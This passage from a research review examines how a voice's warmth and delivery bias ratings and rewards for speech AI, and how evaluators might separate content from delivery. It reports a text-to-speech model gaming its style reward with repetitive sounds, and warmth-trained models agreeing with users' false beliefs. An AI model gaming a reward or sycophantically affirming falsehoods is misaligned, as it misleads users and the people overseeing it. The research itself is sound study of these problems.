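Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a far worse failure in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*. They trained a system to perform lines from Chinese television dramas, using descriptions of the scene and characters. The script fixed the words, so accuracy here means saying the right words, not giving a correct answer.

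The style reward came from another speech model, which received the system's version of a line and then calculated how likely the original actor's version would be to come next. If the two performances had a similar style, the original was easier to predict and the reward was higher. A separate accuracy reward used a speech recogniser to count wrong characters. The researchers tried each reward alone and then both together:

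| Training | Wrong characters | Automatic style score (higher is better) | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.3% | −4.73 | 3.18 |
| Style reward only | 61.1% | −4.59 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.8% | −4.75 | 2.33 |
| Both rewards | 1.1% | −4.64 | 3.58 |

Listeners rated how well the delivery suited the character and scene on a scale from 0.5 to 5. When trained on only the style reward, the system learned to add the same repetitive sounds to the end of each line. It earned the best automatic style score and by far the worst rating from listeners. When trained on only the accuracy reward, it read the words almost perfectly but sounded flatter than before.

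The style score had looked reliable when Ren and colleagues checked it against 32 expert listeners. When two recordings' scores differed by more than 0.1, listeners rated the higher-scoring one higher over 80% of the time. The style-only system scored 0.14 higher than the untrained one, yet listeners thought it was much worse. A reward model can therefore agree well with people on ordinary recordings and still fail badly on the strange ones that training produces.

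The combined reward avoided this by penalizing errors heavily. A line received zero reward if more than 20% of its characters were wrong. Below that limit, each extra percentage point of errors lowered the reward by 0.1, slightly more than the total improvement in style score from the combined training.

Any listener would notice that the style-only system got most of the words wrong. A friendlier assistant that gave slightly worse answers would be much harder to detect. Counting wrong characters wouldn't reveal the worse answers, because a system can read a false sentence perfectly.

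### When content improves but delivery gets worse

Chen and colleagues found a small change in one speech model, in the opposite direction from the usual worry about delivery bias, which is that training will improve an assistant's voice at the expense of its answers.

They trained VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio on spoken replies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored for both meaning and sound. The table shows average scores on five knowledge and reasoning tests (content) and on VStyle, a test of speaking style, role play and empathy (delivery):

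| Training | VITA-Audio content | VITA-Audio delivery | Kimi-Audio content | Kimi-Audio delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 | 2.55 | 69.1 | 2.56 |
| Imitating example replies | 50.7 | 2.59 | 64.9 | 2.71 |
| Fixed pairs of better and worse replies | 35.1 | 1.22 | 61.8 | 1.70 |
| Rewards for newly generated replies | 55.4 | 2.43 | 69.2 | 2.65 |
| Chen and colleagues' combined method | 57.6 | 2.91 | 70.8 | 2.90 |

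The third and fourth rows show the results of preference training that adjusted text and speech tokens together. Rewarding newly generated replies slightly improved VITA-Audio's content but made its delivery worse, while Kimi-Audio improved a little on both. Learning from fixed pairs made both models much worse on both measures. The small changes in delivery may not mean much, because Gemini also scored the delivery test, and listeners might not have heard a difference.

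Content improved more easily partly because Gemini was better at judging it. Preference training relies on comparing replies to the same prompt. When Gemini ranked VITA-Audio's replies this way, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.50 for meaning but only 0.15 for sound. For Kimi-Audio, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.29. All five AI judges that the researchers tried were worse at ranking sound than meaning on both models.

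Another reason is that each reply gets one overall score, which affects every text and speech token in it. If the score is high because the answer was good, training also encourages hundreds of details of the sound that had nothing to do with the score. Chen and colleagues found that the text tokens dominated the changes to the model, while the speech tokens received weak and erratic corrections. Over many replies, those corrections can make the voice less natural.

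Both problems partly protect against delivery bias, because training can't consistently favour warm voices if the judge can't consistently identify them. This protection may not last. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better judge of sound could change their results, and GSRM's reward, which depends almost entirely on sound, did improve delivery. A more accurate judge of sound could help a developer fix a flat voice, but it would also make it easier to train an assistant to sound pleasant.

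Imitating example replies came closest to the feared pattern, since both models' delivery improved but their content got worse. But this training didn't reward a pleasant voice. Chen and colleagues think their 13,510 examples covered too many subjects too thinly and overwrote skills the models already had. An assistant can therefore become more expressive and less knowledgeable in the same round of training without one change causing the other.

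Their combined method uses the reward to change only the text tokens, while the model learns how to speak by imitating the examples. The reward gets more weight, up to 80%, when at least one of the sampled replies is good and their scores differ clearly. This improved content and delivery in both models, and the listeners described earlier preferred the trained version of VITA-Audio.

The reward still depends on the voice because Gemini scores the spoken reply. If VITA-Audio usually speaks friendly sentences in a pleasant tone, that tone could raise their scores, and training would then make friendly sentences more common. Restricting the changes to text tokens protects the voice from erratic corrections, but it doesn't prevent a bias toward the voice's tone from affecting the words.

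### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from text models. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the AI replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, using more empathetic, informal and validating language while keeping the same content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

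*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (final version, *Nature*, 2026) reports that warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above the 7.4-point average.

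To test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of maths and broad knowledge, apart from one small model on one test, so the training hadn't simply damaged them.

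Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this comparison lacks a neutral version. They rebuilt the experiment with 15,870 conversations and three models, and trained one copy of each on the original replies, with no change in tone. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

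| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

The neutral replies did about as much damage as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

This objection is serious for small models, but it doesn't settle the question for larger ones. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters, while the cold versions that kept their accuracy were of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. If the conversations themselves were the problem, the cold versions should have lost accuracy too, though their direct, concise style might have offset some of the loss. Training the larger models on the original replies would show which explanation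 is right.

Shi and colleagues' own results also show warmth reducing accuracy in a way that training data can't explain. Simply instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. But a similar instruction raised a small Llama model's score on a maths test from 39% to 65%, possibly because the long prompt also encouraged it to reason more carefully. The effect of warmth seems to vary a lot between models and tasks.

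Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models by imitation, so their study doesn't show what a reward for warmth would do. Shi and colleagues trained one small text model with an empathy reward. It became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. They call this result preliminary because it comes from a single run.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward on another small text model. An AI judge scored the model's replies using instructions that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them made the model wrongly agree with users 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

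Human votes gave less cause for concern. In three collections of written preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable reply only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

### Warm words and a warm voice

These models produced only text, and a warm voice may not have the same effect as warm wording. "You're right" is friendly, but it's also a claim, so training a model to say it more often can directly make its answers less accurate. A voice can become warmer without changing the words, and in a cascade the voice is added after the answer is written.

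The risk is greater in a single speech model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm wording reduces accuracy because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and models learn the two habits together. Recordings of warm speech may contain the same association. If so, training a model to sound warm could also make it more agreeable, even if nobody rewarded agreement. This is plausible, but the studies here don't test it.

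A fairly simple experiment could test whether training on warm speech makes a model less accurate. Researchers would train one copy of a speech model on scripts read warmly and another copy on the same scripts read neutrally, then ask both copies the same factual questions. The scripts would have to be the same because warm speakers choosing their own words would probably choose warmer ones. If the warm copy made more mistakes, the wording of the training data couldn't explain the difference.

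Even that result wouldn't show that listeners' votes had caused the problem in a real assistant. To show that, researchers would also need to train a reward model on ordinary votes for spoken replies, use it to train an assistant, and measure the assistant's accuracy before and after. They would then have to repeat the training with the voice's influence removed from the votes, because accuracy could fall for other reasons, as it did when Shi and colleagues trained models on neutral replies.

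## How can ratings of content be separated from ratings of delivery?

Researchers can separate ratings of content from ratings of delivery most reliably by recording every reply in both an expressive and a plain voice before anyone votes, so that neither text always has the better delivery. Asking raters to ignore the voice helps, but probably doesn't remove its influence. Researchers can also correct existing votes statistically, though this can remove too much or too little of the voice's effect. In training, developers can reward content and delivery separately, but they have tested only some ways of doing this on speech models.

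### Swapping the deliveries

Suppose listeners compare two answers, A and B, read by the same synthetic voice. When the voice reads A warmly and B flatly, A wins 70% of the votes. Listeners may think A is the better answer, or they may just like the warm delivery. The researchers then swap the deliveries, and A wins 40%. (These figures are invented.)

Let c be the advantage of A's text over B's, and d the advantage of warm delivery over flat, both in log-odds:

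c + d = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

c − d = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

Adding the equations and halving the result gives c = 0.22. Subtracting the second from the first and halving gives d = 0.63. With equal deliveries, A would win just over 55% of votes, and with equal texts, the warm recording would win 65%. A is the slightly better answer, but delivery has almost three times as much effect as content. The first comparison alone would greatly overstate A's lead, and the second alone would make A look worse.

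Whether the 0.63 counts as delivery bias depends on whether the question was about accuracy or preference.

The calculation assumes that warmth adds the same amount whatever the text. Two more comparisons, one with both answers warm and one with both flat, would test this. If the assumption holds, A should win just over 55% of the time in each. If A won 62% when both were flat but only 50% when both were warm, the warm voice would be making it harder for listeners to tell the answers apart, which would be evidence that it keeps them from noticing mistakes.

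The main drawback of this method is that it needs many votes. With 100 independent votes on each arrangement, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about −0.07 to 0.51, so the researchers couldn't be sure that A was better. With 400 on each, it runs from about 0.07 to 0.37. They would also need many pairs of texts, since one pair might be unusual.

In a cascade, where one system writes the reply and another reads it aloud, researchers can easily change the delivery without changing the words. With a model that generates speech directly, they would have to transcribe its replies and have another system read them, so the experiment would test the model's words but not its delivery.

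### Voices, loudness and playing order

A simpler design has one voice read every reply in the same style. This removes differences between voices, but the choice of voice may still affect the ratings. In the main experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, people who read the replies rated their preferred one about 42 points above the other on a 100-point scale, while those who heard them in a neutral voice rated it only 28 points above. In a follow-up, a voice with nearly twice as much pitch variation closed about 61% of the gap between listeners and readers. The evidence for this is weak, and the voice also differed in speaker and speed, but the result suggests that a flat voice can make replies seem more alike than they are.

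To compare whole systems, researchers need several voices from each. Girard and colleagues matched each actor with a randomly chosen voice from every system, of the same sex where they knew it. They analysed each system's eight voices as a sample of how it could sound. Matching voices by sex, as Voice Showdown also does, removes one obvious difference, but the voices can still differ in warmth or liveliness.

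Girard and colleagues also set every clip to the same speech level, because Huo and colleagues found that listeners can prefer louder clips even when they aren't better. This leaves emphasis within a sentence intact, but it makes a soft-spoken reply as loud as a forceful one, so it would be a mistake in a study of whether speaking softly comforts people.

Researchers also need to balance playing order, and they can't assume which position has the advantage. Broukhim's raters scored the second reply slightly higher, while voters in Voice Showdown slightly favoured the first. Playing each pair in both orders, to different listeners, cancels the average effect, but order can still sway individual votes, so raters will disagree more than they otherwise would.

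### Reading the transcript before hearing the voice

Raters could also score the transcript for content before they hear the recording. If the software then locks that score, the voice can't affect it. The score would be locked before the rater forms an overall impression, whereas Anand and colleagues locked an overall vote before asking about details. The content could still influence the later score for delivery, so it would be safer to have different people score delivery.

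Reading takes less time than listening. Broukhim's participants needed 79 seconds for each written comparison and 136 for each spoken one. But readers would miss any meaning carried by stress and intonation.

People may also want different things from a reply they read than from one they hear. Broukhim's readers and listeners favoured different replies for about half the requests. Their preferences differed for 68% of the requests that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of those that stood alone. A transcript score is therefore a good way to check whether an answer is correct, but a poor measure of whether it helped a listener.

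### Can raters ignore a voice when asked?

Many studies rely on instructions to raters, which are easy to add. *TurnGuide* (2025), which presents a method for training spoken dialogue models, had raters compare 30 pairs of conversations using both audio and transcripts. It told them to judge meaning and coherence, and to ignore or play down voice quality, prosody, accent and loudness unless these got in the way of the content.

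The best evidence on the wording of such instructions concerns foreign accents. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, asked 320 people to rate English sentences from 1 to 5. Half the listeners were native English speakers and half were native Japanese speakers. Each person received one of four instructions. The table shows how much higher they rated American speakers than Japanese ones, using only the recordings of real people that the researchers had cleaned up but not resynthesised:

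| Listeners rated how … the speech sounded | English listeners | Japanese listeners |
|---|---|---|
| natural | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| human-like | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| natural as native speech | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| natural as non-native speech | 1.05 | 0.44 |

Asking about human-likeness instead of naturalness cut the gap by about a third among English listeners and about three-fifths among Japanese listeners, but some gap remained even though every speaker was human. Onda and colleagues didn't tell listeners outright to ignore accents, and all four questions were about sound, so a direct instruction to judge only content might work better.

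*Accent Bias in Britain* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), a project on how people judge job candidates with different accents, produced more encouraging results. According to the project's *Training for employers*, speakers with each accent gave both better and worse answers, much like the swapped design above. Lawyers and recruiters rated the answers on their quality, whatever the accent. But the general public gave lower ratings to working-class and ethnic-minority London accents, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Accent bias exists but people can resist the urge to discriminate*.

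The project also tested five ways to reduce accent bias, including asking recruiters to identify and ignore irrelevant information. A short statement that this bias exists seemed to work best, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Could accent bias harm your job prospects*. The Social Mobility Commission reports that reading such a statement before the task significantly reduced differences in ratings of the same response.

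Developers could easily add a similar warning about warm voices, but it might not work as well. Most people know it's unfair to mark someone down for an accent, while liking a friendly voice seems harmless. Professional recruiters also have practice judging answers, which people rating voice recordings may lack.

### Separate scores can still influence each other

Asking for separate scores for content and delivery clarifies what each should measure, but doesn't guarantee that raters will keep them apart. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 118 students each watched one of two interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent separately.

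Most of those who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but hardly anyone in the cold group did. To check that he hadn't looked nicer when he was warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent videos couldn't rule out a change in his accent, however.

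When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said no. Students who had seen the cold interview tended to believe instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A rater's assurance that the voice made no difference is therefore weak evidence.

Chandra and colleagues tested whether asking separate questions changes people's verdicts on spoken AI replies. A student gave an overall verdict on each SpeakBench pair, then rated the pairs again, this time scoring content, voice quality and manner of speaking before the overall verdict. The two overall verdicts matched for 75% of pairs, and nearly all the changes involved ties. When the student picked a winner both times, it was the same one 97.5% of the time. The voice may have had little influence on the student's first choices, or scoring the qualities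 separately may not have removed that influence.

As with MTalk-Bench, a correlation between the two scores could reflect real quality as well as a halo effect. The review *Nature and consequences of halo error* therefore recommends that applied researchers stop using such correlations to measure halo effects. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, an experiment with videotapes, found that raters exaggerated the link between qualities only when the real link was weak.

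Researchers can separate the two by recording every text in both a warm and a neutral voice, so that warmth is unrelated to the quality of the content. If the same text gets a higher content score when it is read warmly, the delivery must be responsible. Researchers could also tell half the raters to ignore the voice and measure how much this reduces d, the standardized difference in content scores between the two versions. If d fell from 0.63 to 0.20, the warm version of a text would still win 55% of votes.

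### Correcting the votes afterwards

Developers often have votes on ordinary replies and can't go back and record them differently. They can instead use style control, the adjustment that Voice Showdown makes for length and formatting.

In 2024, LMSYS, the group behind the Chatbot Arena ranking of written chatbots, introduced the method there. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how it added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for length, headings, bold text and lists. Each term uses the relative difference between the replies:

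(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

On this measure of length, 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same, but 20 and 40 are very different. Length mattered most, and between two equally strong models, a reply one standard deviation longer on this measure would win about 56% of votes. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

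Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default view since May 2025 on Arena.ai, which now hosts the ranking. They used the same four features to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained. The coefficient for length was 0.17 in their first round of voting and 0.39 in the second, compared with 0.25 in the 2024 analysis. The coefficient for lists was 0.29 and then 0.22, compared with 0.03 in 2024. These estimates are imprecise because each round had only about 800 to 1,100 votes, but using a correction estimated from a different set of votes would clearly be risky.

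A version for spoken replies would add measurements of the voice:

log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + p × (A's extra pitch variation) + r × (A's extra speaking rate) + w × (A's extra warmth)

As before, s is a model's strength. The calculation would also keep the terms for playing order and text length. Software can measure pitch variation and speaking rate, but people have to rate warmth, preferably people who didn't vote. Voters may describe whichever reply they chose as warmer. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation makes the coefficients easier to compare.

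Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, its replies average one standard deviation warmer, and each standard deviation of warmth adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. A's lead in log-odds is 0.41, of which warmth accounts for 0.3. If both models sounded equally warm, A's lead would be 0.11, and it would win about 53% of votes.

This works only if each model's warmth varies. If model A always sounds equally warm, a higher w with a lower s(A) predicts the same votes as a lower w with a higher s(A), so no number of votes could separate the two. Giving each model several voices would help if some were warmer than others. The formula also assumes that more of a delivery trait is always better or always worse. Since people dislike speech that is too fast or overdone, analysts should probably add squared terms that allow for a best level in between.

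Girard and colleagues' analysis of seven features of delivery used this method but did not include ratings of warmth. No two features had a correlation above 0.20, so their effects were fairly easy to separate. Ordinary replies would be harder to analyse because their words also differ, and the words can affect delivery. For example, an assistant might slow down to read out a phone number.

### When the correction removes too much

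Adjusting ratings for warmth can remove something listeners were right to value. For example, a gentle voice is part of a good reply to someone whose father has just died. An adjusted ranking shows how the models might compare if they all sounded equally warm, not which one people would rather talk to.

The correction can also remove credit for better answers. Suppose listeners don't care about warmth, but a model tends to sound warmer when it has interpreted the request correctly. If a reply that is one standard deviation warmer also has content worth an extra 0.3 in log-odds, the calculation will set w at about 0.3, just as it would if listeners had been voting for warmth. The correction would then subtract the credit for the better content.

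Poor measurements of warmth cause the opposite error. If half the variation in the measured warmth differences is random noise, the estimate of w will be only about half what it should be, and the models' estimated strengths will still include the rest of the advantage of a warm voice.

Evidence from written replies suggests that over-correction is a real possibility. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. When they considered bold text alone, a reply with one standard deviation more of it had 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% when they controlled for other formatting, and to 11% when they also controlled for length and language. These features usually occur together, so the estimate for one depends heavily on which others are included.

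Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but it didn't bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. Across 38 models, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmark results. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the features. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven measures of ability that Zilinskas and colleagues tried, although each decrease could be due to chance.

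They recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side. That is sensible, but readers still can't tell which ranking is more accurate. A swapped-delivery experiment could estimate w better, because the researchers would decide which replies sounded warm. Analysts could then subtract that estimate from ordinary votes, provided the experiment used similar voices and requests. LMSYS also planned randomised trials for text. When a task has a clear right outcome, it's simpler to check the outcome directly, as Artificial Analysis does with bookings and orders.

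### Separating content and delivery in training

A reward model trained on overall votes gives delivery a fixed weight that its developers didn't choose. If they train separate rewards for content and delivery, they can set the balance themselves. Chen and colleagues used separate scores for meaning and sound to train speech models, but the judge heard the voice while scoring both.

Developers could keep the voice from affecting content scores by giving the content reward model only transcripts. Alternatively, they could give it audio and train it on pairs of recordings with the same words in warm and flat deliveries, labelling every pair a tie to discourage it from using the voice. Both approaches still need accurate judgments of content, and neither helps if the reward model favours friendly wording.

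Another option is to ignore delivery until the content reaches a minimum score:

reward = content, if content is below the minimum

reward = content + b × delivery, otherwise

With a check for correctness, the reply "either twenty-eight or twenty-nine" would get no credit for its friendly tone. But the minimum score wouldn't change how the reward weighs two acceptable replies. In the earlier example of choosing training pairs, both replies would pass a minimum of 4 for meaning, and the less complete but better-sounding one would still be chosen.

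A stricter rule compares content first and uses delivery only to break ties. It would favour the complete reply, but even a tiny error in the content score could outweigh a large difference in delivery, so developers would have to decide how close two content scores must be to count as a tie.

Ren and colleagues' limit on wrong characters was a minimum score of this kind, though it covered only how accurately a text-to-speech system read its script. Chandra and colleagues tried two related rules for automatic judges. On SpeakBench, they compared replies on content first and used the other scores to break ties. On S2S-Arena, they capped a reply's overall rating at the lower of its content and manner ratings. Both rules matched people's overall verdicts better than a majority vote of the separate scores did, though the researchers had chosen each rule to suit its dataset. They used the rules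 only for judging, so using them to train a voice assistant's answers remains a proposal.

Developers can also reward delivery that suits the situation, which weakens the incentive for an assistant to always sound as warm as possible. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a speech model in *ParaS2S*. In one of their examples, a user says the city is planning a new mall nearby. A good reply is cheerful if the user sounds happy. If the user sounds angry, it is sympathetic and asks what the problem is.

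Researchers built a judge that transcribes the words and describes the tone in separate steps. They trained parts of it on recordings of the same sentences spoken in different styles, to make it rely on the voice. A language model then used the transcript and the description of tone to score how well each reply's content and tone suited the user. Because this process was slow, they trained a faster reward model to imitate it.

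Training with this reward improved the suitability of the replies by more than 10% over training on examples alone, in both automatic scores and human ratings. It also needed only ten hours of example conversations to match training on examples with five times as many.

This shows that developers can train for suitable delivery, but it doesn't separate delivery from content, because each reply still gets one combined score. The benchmark also left out questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's tone, such as who the US president is, so it can't show whether training changed the model's factual accuracy.
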